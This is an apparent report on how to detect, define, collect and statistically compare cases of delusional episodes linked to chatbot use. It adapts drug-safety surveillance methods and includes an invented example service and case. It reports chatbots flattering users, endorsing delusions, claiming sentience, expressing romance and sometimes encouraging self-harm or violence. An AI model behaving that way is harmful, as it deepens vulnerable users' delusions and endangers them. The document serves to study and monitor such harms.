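In the example service, monitoring the top 10% of users instead of the top 1% adds 900,000 people and finds nine more episodes in three months. In a real service, the number of additional episodes found would probably taper off more gradually, because risk is unlikely to jump at exactly the 99th percentile.

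The curve can mislead when there are few cases. If 10 of 20 cases were heavy users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The curve can also mislead if heavy use affects which cases are found. A mother who has seen her son typing to a chatbot until dawn will suspect the chatbot, while a lighter user's family may never mention it. The analyst therefore needs cases from a source that asks everyone about chatbots, such as a clinic that asks every new patient.

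Even with a hundredfold difference in risk, 99 of the old model's 199 episodes in the example fall outside the heavy group, and a company that watched only heavy users would miss them. A large number of people at low risk can produce as many cases as a small number at high risk, a pattern the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made famous in the 1980s through his work on heart disease. This leads to Rose's prevention paradox, which is that a measure that prevents many cases across a population may offer very little to each person who takes part.

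Halving the risk among heavy users would prevent 50 episodes and lower each user's risk by 1 in 2,000. Halving it among everyone else would prevent about as many, but lower each person's risk by only 1 in 200,000. So a measure aimed at heavy users can be fairly intrusive, such as a compulsory break after several hours, while a measure for all users must barely inconvenience them. Making the model less sycophantic might meet that requirement.

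The company should look for episodes among all its users and use the heavy group to detect changes in risk. An episode in someone who used the chatbot for ten minutes a day may well be more likely to be a coincidence that no change to the chatbot would prevent. That would be a reason to care less about episodes among lighter users, but the company can only find out if it's true by collecting those cases too.

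### Levels of certainty

Vaccine researchers faced a similar problem because doctors in different countries used the same words for different events. The Brighton Collaboration, which *The Logic of Surveillance Guidelines* describes as a global network of experts, writes case definitions so that researchers can compare counts across countries. Most of these definitions grade how certain it is that the event happened.

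*Neonatal encephalopathy* defines a case of disturbed brain function in newborn babies at three levels of certainty. At every level, the baby must have been born at 35 weeks or later and have seizures or an abnormal level of alertness. A definite case also has both difficulty breathing and poor muscle tone. A probable case has one of the two, and a possible case has neither.

The usual scale has two further categories. *Neonatal seizures* uses one for reports with too little information to meet the definition, and the other is for events that are not cases. The reviewer starts at the lowest level of certainty, moves up as far as the evidence allows, and records that level. Keeping "not enough information" separate from "not a case" is very important for chatbots because many accounts will be a few lines from a worried relative.

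These levels do not indicate whether the vaccine caused the event. In *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings*, three physicians at Ethiopia's largest referral hospital looked for 11 conditions among patients eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine, vaccinated or not, and found 203 cases. If they had searched more thoroughly among vaccinated patients, the search itself would have created an apparent link between the vaccine and the conditions.

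A definition of a delusional episode involving a chatbot could follow the same plan. At levels 1 to 3, it would require that:

- the person held a specific false belief for more than a day;
- they kept it when they met evidence against it;
- people of their culture or faith do not normally share it;
- they discussed the belief with the chatbot while they held it.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
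| 1. Definite | As level 3, and a mental health clinician examined the person during the episode and recorded a delusion |
| 2. Probable | As level 3, and messages or conversation records from the time show the person holding the belief against contrary evidence |
| 3. Possible | The person, or someone who knew them at the time, describes events that meet all four criteria |
| 4. Insufficient evidence | The account leaves at least one criterion undecided |
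| 5. Not a case | The evidence shows that at least one criterion was not met |

The last criterion excludes people who have delusions about AI but do not use it. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found 28 such patients in the records of an American medical centre, and another 28 whose psychosis had apparently been worsened by chatbot use. The criterion does not require the chatbot to have agreed with the belief, because otherwise every case would involve agreement by definition and researchers could not use the cases to test whether agreement is dangerous.

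A count limited to level 1 would be the most accurate, but it would depend on access to psychiatrists. A poor region could appear safer than a rich one because psychiatrists had examined fewer people there. It is better to publish the count at each level.

The Brighton definitions are also hard to use in practice, and a chatbot definition probably would be too. *The Logic of Surveillance Guidelines* reports that clinicians struggle to check symptoms against long, article-like texts, and that the software built to help them does not define the symptoms. A chatbot definition that included the phrase "evidence against the belief" would need to give examples, such as a mathematician's correction or a bank statement.

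### Severity and separate fields

Certainty and severity are different things. A well-documented belief may do little damage, and a vague report may describe a death. *Neonatal seizures* gives the international criteria for a serious event after vaccination: death, danger to life, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, or another medically important event. Most of these transfer easily, but a person can lose a job and a marriage to a delusion without ever seeing a doctor. A scale for chatbot episodes could have four grades:

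- **Fatal:** the person or someone else died.
- **Critical:** there was danger to life, violence, a hospital admission or lasting disability.
- **Major:** the person lost a job, home, custody of a child or most of their savings, or could not look after themselves for a week.
- **Limited:** there was distress, lost sleep or conflict, without any of the losses above.

The first three grades would count as serious. "Major" goes beyond the medical criteria, so the company should report it separately when comparing its figures with those for medicines.

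The severity scale has to grade what happened to the person. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) uses a five-step scale, from likely death or irreversible harm to no foreseeable harm, to grade what could happen if someone followed a chatbot's reply. That scale is useful for testing models, but it would be a misleading measure of episodes because many people ignore terrible advice and some fall ill after mild flattery.

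Each record should therefore have separate fields for the symptom, the chatbot's behaviour and the consequence. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) is a good model for the behaviour field. It scores several behaviours independently from 1 to 10 and describes both ends of each scale. On the scale for minimising symptoms, for instance, 1 means appropriate caution and 10 means repeated or explicit dismissal of serious warning signs.

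*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a similar division into five parts: the type of problem, its presumed mechanism, its severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. Recording vulnerability and system features makes sense, but recording a presumed mechanism is riskier at this stage, because a reviewer who has already written down how the chatbot caused the harm may interpret the rest of the account to fit that explanation.

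Each record should also describe one episode in one person. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how much this rule can change a count. Its case study on conversational AI and self-harm included composite stories, one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. After removing these and merging duplicates, the researchers had one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. Four people were harmed in the three 2025 cases, so the number of cases and the number of victims need separate fields. In *Multisystem Inflammatory Syndrome in Children Following COVID-19 Vaccination*, vaccine researchers also removed duplicate reports before assigning Brighton levels.

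### Four roles a chatbot can play

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a typology in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, because they thought "AI psychosis" covered several different things. It describes four roles:

- **Catalyst:** the chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them.
- **Amplifier:** it makes existing symptoms worse.
- **Coauthor:** it develops a harmful story with the user over time and encourages risky action. Torous gives the example of a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had supported his plan.
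- **Object:** it becomes what the delusion is about, as when a person who is developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

The distinction between catalyst and object matters in practice. Torous argues that a person who is already developing schizophrenia would probably go on to develop it even if someone took the chatbot away. He considers true catalyst cases very rare and hard to prove.

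Bergson and colleagues applied the typology to the 28 patients in whom chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. They classed 18 as amplifier cases, six as object cases, three as catalyst cases and none as coauthor cases. One case didn't fit any category. Two raters agreed on 83.3% of their classifications, and a third settled the rest.

The number of catalyst cases depends heavily on what "no history" means. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, yet only three counted as catalyst cases. Most of the 28 had already received some psychiatric treatment, and early symptoms can precede a first episode by months. The raters may have found no coauthor cases because they worked from clinicians' notes, which are unlikely to describe how a story developed over hundreds of messages.

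The roles also overlap, since one chatbot could set off a first delusion, help to write it and be its subject. "Object" describes the content of a delusion and "coauthor" describes the chatbot's behaviour, while "catalyst" and "amplifier" are judgements about cause that depend on the patient's history. The typology is more useful for assessing a case than for deciding whether something is a case, so the initial record should include the facts needed to assign the roles: psychiatric history, the date of the first symptoms, the content of the belief and what the chatbot wrote.

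### What 19 harmed users' transcripts contained

Moore and colleagues described behaviour in great detail. They collected conversation records through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They left out records with no evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 they kept show them. Where the model is known, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

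The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the records and drafted 53 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do. They reduced these to 28 over several rounds of discussion and testing. They could not code every message by hand, so they used a Gemini model. It read each message along with the three before it and rated how well each code fit on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match. For codes about self-harm and violence, and a few others, the threshold was 9.

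To check the model, three people independently judged 560 messages, 20 per code. The model had flagged half of them, and the other half were random. The table gives the average frequency of some chatbot behaviours across the 19 participants, and how many of the flagged messages in this sample were confirmed by a majority of the three judges.

| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Flagged messages confirmed by people |
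|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claims abilities it does not have | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |

The findings on sentience and romance look fairly solid. The figure for grand significance is probably too high, since people rejected nine of the 13 flagged messages. The overall sycophancy figure of more than 80% is also uncertain, because Moore and colleagues give it as more than 70% elsewhere in the same paper.

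After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point. The researchers can't tell whether romance prolonged the conversations or whether people who were already deeply involved were more likely to become romantic.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, which two of the researchers checked by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. In the 82 messages with violent thoughts, it encouraged the user a third of the time according to one passage and 17% according to another. Even the lower figure would be alarming, but the evidence for both is limited. Only two of the 19 people wrote more than four violent messages, and human judges confirmed just three of ten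 replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence.

### How much reviewers agree

The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can flatter them. If an event is rare, two people who both write "no" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if they never pick out the same case. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

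Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept their overall proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

The clinicians who rated the accounts for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* agreed 93.5% of the time on whether someone had harmed another person, but kappa was only 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. They agreed only 70.8% of the time on whether the person had delusions, but kappa was higher, at 0.52. They agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide and poorly (kappa 0.35) on whether this was the person's first mental illness, which a reviewer must know to identify a catalyst case.

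In Moore and colleagues' study, the three human judges reached 0.61 on a version of kappa for more than two people. The model reached 0.57 against the human majority across all 560 messages. The half of the sample drawn at random shows what this does to a count:

| 280 random messages | People: present | People: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 19 | 30 |
| Model: absent | 6 | 225 |

The model and the people agreed on 244 of the 280 messages, or 87.1%. They would agree on 76.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.871 − 0.767) ÷ (1 − 0.767), or about 0.45, which is moderate agreement. But the model found 49 matches, nearly twice the 25 that the people found.

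If the company in the example switched from human reviewers to a model with this error pattern in the month it released its new chatbot, its count of episodes would almost double even if the chatbot were perfectly safe. The real increase in the example, from 199 to 399, is about the same size. The company can guard against this by having every new reviewer, human or machine, classify the same fixed set of old accounts before starting. If a new reviewer finds twice as many cases in that set as earlier reviewers did, the company will know that the standard has changed.

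### A borderline account

In an invented report to the example service, a woman writes about her brother, a 31-year-old warehouse supervisor. For three weeks he talked to the chatbot until about four in the morning and came to believe that their dead father was sending him messages through it. She asked the chatbot the same questions from her own account and got similar "messages". He replied that their father must be trying to reach her too. He stopped going to work and lost his job. A family doctor recorded insomnia and prescribed sleeping tablets. A month later he no longer held the belief, and he now says he "half knew" it wasn't real.

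The sister encloses four screenshots. In two, the chatbot writes in the father's voice, and in one it says that it cannot contact the dead. None shows her brother's replies. She adds that the family sometimes visits a medium.

The belief lasted more than a day, he discussed it with the chatbot, and he explained away his sister's experiment. The cultural criterion is harder to apply because the supposed contact was through a chatbot. Contact with the dead is a normal belief in this family, but the sister, who shares it, was alarmed by the idea of contact through a commercial chatbot. A reviewer could reasonably decide that the criterion is met. The phrase "half knew" is a reason for doubt, though people often describe a past delusion more mildly than they experienced it.

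The account therefore reaches level 3, a possible case. It does not reach level 2, because the screenshots don't show him holding the belief against contrary evidence, and it does not reach level 1, because no mental health clinician examined him. The lost job makes the severity major. Under chatbot behaviour, the reviewer should record both the messages in the father's voice and the denial, and note that the sister chose the screenshots. The role stays blank until someone asks about his psychiatric history.

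With the brother's permission, the company could check the full conversation. If it shows that he dismissed the chatbot's denial as something it had been told to write, the case moves up to level 2. If it shows that he asked the chatbot to play his father and kept treating the exchange as a game, the case moves to level 5 and is no longer counted.

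## Collecting reports from users, families and clinicians

An account like the sister's is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Voluntary reporting is cheap and can reveal harms nobody thought to look for. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), designers of a reporting scheme have to decide which events to collect, what to ask about them, who may or must report, and who receives the information. These choices largely determine which cases the scheme finds.

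### From a report to a database entry

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme. Doctors and the public can report through a website, an app or a telephone line, and *The Yellow Card scheme* says doctors can also report from some clinical software. YCC Scotland's patient leaflet, *Patient Yellow Card 2018* (2020), says a suspicion is enough to make a report, and that people can report for a child, for someone in their care or for anyone who asks them to.

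A valid report needs a reporter, a patient, a product and an event. MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* and the international rules that the European Medicines Agency publishes as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) both require all four. The requirements are minimal. A patient's sex or approximate age is enough to identify them as a specific person, but "a few patients" is not.

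Staff check that the four elements are present and ask for any that are missing. They give the reporter a registration number, which links any later information to the same record. They also look for earlier reports of the same event. They keep the reporter's own words but add standard terms from a medical dictionary called MedDRA, so that a computer can count "couldn't sleep" and "up all night" together as insomnia. Someone with medical training then considers how serious the event was and what else might explain it. Events that are both serious and unexpected for that product have the highest priority for follow-up.

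Under the EMA guideline, any spontaneously reported event counts as a suspected reaction, even if the reporter never mentions a cause. The database therefore contains many coincidences, and an entry does not show that the medicine did harm.

### What a chatbot report should contain

The same four elements work for chatbots, with the user in place of the patient. But a report with only those four would be of limited use, because one product name can cover several models and thousands of patterns of use. A chatbot form could ask for the following, with only the first four rows compulsory:

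| Field | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Are you the user, a relative, a friend or a clinician? What did you see yourself? |
| User | Age group or sex; a name only if the person agrees |
| Product | Which chatbot, and which model if known? |
| Event | What happened, in your own words? |
| Dates | When did heavy use, the first symptoms and the worst point occur? |
| Memory | Could the chatbot draw on earlier conversations? |
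| Pattern of use | Hours on a typical day, longest session, use at night, text or voice |
| Other causes | Earlier illness, medicines, cannabis and other drugs, bereavement, and when sleep began to suffer |
| After stopping | Did the symptoms fade when use stopped, and return if it resumed? |
| Conversation | Does the user agree to share it, and which parts? |

The second-to-last question comes from medicine, where the MHRA asks what happened if the patient took the drug again. The question about sleep needs a date because lost sleep can cause mania, be a symptom of it, or result from talking to a chatbot all night.

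Few users will know which model they used, and a relative almost certainly won't. A company can look up the model if the user agrees to identify the account. A regulator or support group would have to infer it from the date, so the date is one of the most valuable answers on the form. Long forms put people off, so the scheme should accept a report with most optional rows blank. AWTTC, the Welsh centre that promotes Yellow Card reporting, tells the public that an incomplete form doesn't matter.

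### The 185 accounts from the Human Line Project

The largest published collection of such reports came from a support group, the Human Line Project. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, began by searching Reddit for people with similar experiences and inviting them to fill in a Google form. He told NPR, in a story carried by WAER (2026), that he messaged about 25 people in the first week and received around ten responses, six of which described deaths or hospital admissions.

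The group later collected accounts through its website. For *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, researchers at King's College London reviewed the 237 responses sent between August 2025 and February 2026, and removed 52 that were duplicates, empty or too short on detail to use. Users wrote 95 of the remaining 185 about themselves, and other people, mostly parents, siblings, children and partners, wrote the other 90.

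Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published figures count only features marked as present. Brisson co-authored the study, but the King's researchers coded and analyzed the accounts independently of his group.

The raters found delusions in 102 accounts (55%). Of these, 58 included grandiose beliefs, 35 persecutory beliefs and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. The chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people were admitted to hospital, 31 lost a job and four died by suicide. Some of those who died may also have been in hospital, so at most 23% of the accounts involved a death or an admission, compared with 60% of Brisson's first ten. The difference could be due to chance or to how he found those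 ten people. Neither figure measures how often chatbot users come to harm.

The accounts that users wrote differ greatly from those that other people wrote:

| Feature marked as present | Accounts by users (95) | Accounts by other people (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Symptoms continuing at the time of the report | 6.3% | 26.7% |
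| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Affected person under 18 | 12.6% | 1.1% |

Insight here means a person's awareness that they are ill or that their beliefs may be false. Someone who has lost it has no reason to report a harm, because they can't tell that anything has gone wrong. A form open only to users would have collected just 21 of the 75 accounts describing loss of insight, and no reports of the four suicides.

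Users also report severe cases. Their accounts describe hospital admission almost as often as other accounts do, and a form open only to users would have captured 19 of the 39 admissions. This may be because many users report after they have recovered enough to recognise what happened, while relatives often write during the episode. If so, a form for users would capture many severe cases, but late.

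A form open only to relatives would have missed 12 of the 13 people under 18 and 20 of the 21 accounts in which the chatbot encouraged harm, probably because relatives seldom see the conversation. Clinicians could add a diagnosis made at the time, which neither users nor relatives can provide.

Some of the differences in the table may come from the questions. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, which makes the figure of 84.4% hard to interpret. It did not ask about insight, so the gap in insight is more convincing, although a question about whether the person thought the AI was alive may have prompted some of the answers. It also did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the study's overall figure of 32.4% with previous mental illness is too low to rely on, since 54.7% of users reported a psychiatric diagnosis of their own. One item asks "What is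 your gender?" among questions about the affected person, so a mother writing about her son could give either her own gender or his.

The onset dates show why a form should ask about models and memory. Only 86 accounts gave a month, and most of those fell between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update and introduced memory across conversations. Either change might have caused a real increase, but so might growth in the number of users. The relatives' form also opened in August, so it would tend to attract recent cases even without a real increase. It asked for the platform and a single date but not the model or memory setting, so its answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

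The researchers describe their results as preliminary signal detection. Nobody verified the accounts, and a feature that an account doesn't mention may still have been present. The study is good evidence that serious episodes of this kind occur and of how they look to the people involved. It cannot show how often they occur or that a chatbot caused any of them.

### Why people do not report

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme to cover mental health harms from AI. The MHRA has done some of the groundwork. Its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) includes therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions among its examples for manufacturers. But research the agency commissioned suggests that opening the scheme to chatbots would not by itself produce many reports.

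Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, spoke to 200 people about harm from digital mental health tools, such as apps for mood tracking or therapy exercises. They held 24 focus groups with adults and six with teenagers, and interviewed 30 professionals, including social workers, family doctors and therapists. Nobody suggested reporting a harmful app to the Yellow Card scheme until the researchers brought it up.

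Most people said they would stop using an app that seemed to be harming them, and probably delete it. They expected harm to be very hard to recognise in themselves, because their mental health went up and down for many reasons. Some would blame themselves or feel they had no right to complain about something free. Others doubted that a report would change anything, or thought making one would be too hard while unwell. Reporters also receive no treatment or compensation for sending a Yellow Card, which Humphreys and colleagues compare to giving blood.

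They describe reporting as a series of conditions. A person has to understand that the product can do harm, recognise that harm may have happened, know where to report it, and feel confident and motivated enough to do so. To use invented figures, if half of the affected people met the first condition and half of those remaining met each later one, only 1 in 16 would report. Making sure everyone knew where to report would double the number of reports, but 7 in 8 affected people would still not report.

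The focus groups wanted reporting to be part of the app, with one channel for good and bad experiences. The app might occasionally ask users to rate how things were going and, after a very low score, ask about harm and offer a link to the regulator. This would probably work for someone the app had made anxious, but it would work badly for delusions, because a person who believes a chatbot has revealed a great discovery to him will give it the highest score.

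The participants also liked the idea of reports from relatives and clinicians, but expected these to require the user's consent. In a delusional episode, requiring consent would exclude many of the reports that the King's study found most informative about loss of insight. A better rule would let relatives report what they saw without the user's permission, but require the user's consent before anyone opened the conversation. Relatives also need a public web page for reporting, since those without access to the account can't use a report button inside the app.

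These findings come from discussions in which people said what they thought they would do, and most of them considered the apps in question low-risk. The findings are more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating how many people each one stops. Shame may be a larger obstacle with chatbots. Members of the Human Line Project's support chat told Futurism that people who described their delusions online faced ridicule and blame.

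Clinicians could supply better-documented reports, but they need prompting too. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many drug safety signals begin with one clinician who decides an event is worth reporting. Humphreys and colleagues found that health professionals knew the Yellow Card scheme much better than the public did, but most didn't think of using it for an app.

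### How many cases go missing

Medicine offers the best available guide to the scale of under-reporting. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was lower, at 85%.

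Even severe harms can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found, over six years, 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which large areas of skin detach. The national scheme had received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, by contrast, doctors had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, so local reporting habits can make a large difference.

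If the example service received reports at the rates in Hazell and Shakir's review, it would see only a few of its cases:

| Invented figures, three months | Episodes | Reports if 98% go unreported | Reports if 94% go unreported | Reports if 82% go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 199 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| New model | 399 | 8 | 24 | 72 |

Twelve reports in three months is about one a week from a service with 10 million users. The company cannot confidently estimate the number of episodes from these reports, because 12 reports could represent anything from about 67 episodes to about 600. A rise from 12 to 24 could mean that the new model had doubled the number of episodes, or that a news story had persuaded twice as many families to write. The count also varies by chance, and would usually fall between 6 and 19 if 12 reports were expected.

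Uneven reporting can also distort who appears to be at risk. Suppose that harmful episodes are split evenly between heavy users and other users, but 10% of heavy users' episodes lead to a report and only 2% of other users' do. The company still receives about 12 reports, but ten of them concern heavy users, so harm appears to fall on heavy users five times as often as on others.

Nobody has measured under-reporting for chatbots. It may well be worse than for medicines, because doctors have been encouraged for decades to report drug reactions and few ask patients about chatbots. But a chatbot company can put a report link in front of every user, which no drug manufacturer can do. A company could estimate its under-reporting rate by finding cases independently, for example through clinics that ask every new patient about chatbot use, and checking how many were also reported to the company.

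### Complaints, news stories and incident databases

Other collections of cases already exist, but each captures some kinds of case more than others. People who complain to a consumer regulator often want redress as well as protection for others, so complaint files probably contain many reports of lost money but few details of symptoms, medicines or sleep. These files are still worth searching for unusual accounts, especially ones from before a dedicated reporting scheme opened.

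Newspapers favor dramatic cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles about 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with enough information to grade severity, 35 (57%) described a suicide, compared with 2% of the accounts in the King's study. The share is higher partly because reporters cover deaths and partly because Hudon's search terms included "ChatGPT suicide". Hudon's percentages also count articles instead of people, so a death that ten newspapers covered can count ten times. Only one of the 61 articles drew on police or medical documents, while more than half relied on chat logs or screenshots.

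Incident databases collect news stories and submissions about harm from AI. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that their coverage is very uneven, since most people have never heard of them and reporting is voluntary. One or two entries can also change their totals enormously.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them, and to estimate the number of harms in each entry. It found two entries and two harms for 2024, and 12 entries and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025, an apparent increase in harms of at least 5,000-fold.

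Six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories about large numbers of users. Nearly the whole total came from two of the composite stories, one based on OpenAI's estimate of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. A second database, run by the OECD, produced 77 matches for 2025, but these covered only the three individual cases mentioned earlier.

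These totals are not rates because they have no denominator, and they mix counts of people with estimates. The same researchers also tried to estimate a rate from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. They estimated that Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore rose, but their share fell from about 60% to about 33%.

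The evidence for that fall is weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated the bad responses by applying OpenAI's own ratings of its models to every chatbot on the market. The improvement therefore follows almost directly from those ratings. But the calculation shows how a count can rise while the risk in each conversation falls, which no list of incidents could reveal.

### Duplicates, false reports and privacy

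The brother in the earlier example could report his own episode after his sister and family doctor had already reported it. One of them might also write to both the company and the regulator. If three of the example service's 12 cases were each reported twice, the company would count 15 reports and see a false increase of 25%. Serious episodes probably produce more duplicates because they involve more people.

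To find reports about the same case, staff can compare ages, places, dates and details of the user's belief, though two witnesses may disagree about any of these. They should merge matching reports into one case but keep both accounts, because a sister may know when her brother stopped sleeping, while only he may know what he asked the chatbot.

False reports are harder to handle. A rival or someone planning a lawsuit might invent a case, and screenshots are easy to fake. Under the EMA guideline, a username alone is not enough evidence of a real person, and the reporter must have experienced the event or have first-hand information about it. A sister who watched her brother's behaviour would qualify, unlike a stranger who read about him on Reddit. The guideline uses "second-hand" for the stranger's report, while the King's researchers use it for the sister's. If the user agrees, a company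 can also check whether the conversation took place.

Staff should not discard a message just because it sounds absurd. The authorities that Allan Brooks contacted never answered him. A user who tells customer support that the chatbot has become conscious and needs rescuing may be describing an episode in progress without knowing it. Support staff need a way to pass such messages to the people who assess reports, because some of the most severe cases may be reported only this way.

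Privacy protects reporters and affects how many people report. According to AWTTC, the Yellow Card scheme does not pass personal details outside the MHRA without the reporter's permission, and leaves them out of responses to freedom of information requests. A chatbot scheme would need similar promises, but conversations are harder to anonymise than a list of medicines. Months of messages can identify someone through details such as their job, their street or a parent's death, and they often contain private information about other people.

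It is safest to store contact details separately from the report and link the two with a code that only a few staff can use. The Human Line Project removed contact details altogether before sending its data to King's College London, which protected the people concerned but meant that the researchers could not ask anyone to clarify an ambiguous report. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised cases with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would be valuable for comparison, but users who came to no harm have had less reason to expect that anyone would study their conversations.

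### Replying to people in crisis

In the King's study, 24 of the 90 accounts from relatives and others described ongoing symptoms. Some people who fill in a form to report chatbot harms will therefore need help that day. Patient.info tells readers that the Yellow Card scheme is a reporting tool, not a health service, and directs them to a doctor or the emergency number. A chatbot scheme should at least put the same advice before its first question, adapted to the reporter's country.

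The form should then ask whether anyone is in immediate danger. If so, it should show how to get emergency help and let the reporter finish later. A trained person should read these reports within hours, including at weekends, and know when the law allows them to contact emergency services. Some participants in Humphreys and colleagues' study wanted a helpline, like those for gambling, that could offer support and take a report in the same call. A helpline would cost much more than a web form, but it would give a frightened relative a reason to make contact during the episode.

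An automatic reply to a report should not argue with the user's belief or confirm it, and the company should not let the chatbot named in the report write the reply. A user who thinks the chatbot is sending him messages could easily take its reply as another one.

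## Comparing reports across products and model versions

Voluntary reports may show that delusions make up an unusually large share of one chatbot's reports, though they cannot show how often the chatbot harms people. Disproportionality analysis tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. If one chatbot's users report every kind of problem twice as readily as users of other chatbots, its delusion reports and its other reports both double, so the share stays the same.

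### The two-by-two table

Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 reports about chatbots. Chatbot A is the example service after the release of its new model, and people have reported 30 of its 399 delusional episodes. The "other" reports concern problems such as self-harm, dangerous medical advice and lost money.

| Invented figures | Delusion reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 (a) | 170 (b) | 200 |
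| All other chatbots | 40 (c) | 760 (d) | 800 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which the FDA calls the foundation of many of these methods. It divides the share of A's reports that concern delusions by the same share for all other chatbots:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 15% ÷ 5% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares, comparing delusion reports directly with other reports:

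ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 170) ÷ (40 ÷ 760) = 3.35

The information component compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if A's reports had the same mix as the whole database. Delusions make up 7% of all reports, so we would expect 14 among A's 200.

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 ÷ 14.5) ≈ 1.07

A score of 0 means that the harm appears as often as expected, and a score of 1 means roughly twice as often. *Molecular basis of mood and cognitive adverse events* credits this formula to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the World Health Organization's database of drug reports. Without the added halves, the result would be 1.10. The observed number is only about twice the expected number, even though the PRR is 3.0, because the 7% includes A's own reports.

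Each measure has a margin of error. For the odds ratio, the 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which gives 2.0 to 5.5. The 70 delusion reports account for nearly 90% of the sum under the square root, so collecting more reports of other harms would barely narrow the interval.

### The Evans screening criteria

Analysts need a rule for deciding which ratios to investigate. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if product and harm were unrelated:

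χ² = N(ad − bc)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

N is the total number of reports. If product and harm were unrelated, chi-squared would exceed 4 by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Chatbot A passes easily, with 30 cases, a PRR of 3.0 and a chi-squared of about 25. A table one-tenth the size, with 3 delusions in 20 reports for A and 4 in 80 for the rest, would have the same PRR but would fail because its chi-squared would be only 2.5.

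The old model would also have failed. If people had reported its 199 episodes at the same rate, it would have had 15 delusion reports and, with the same 170 other reports, a PRR of 1.6. The criteria detect the doubling of episodes here only because reporting habits did not change.

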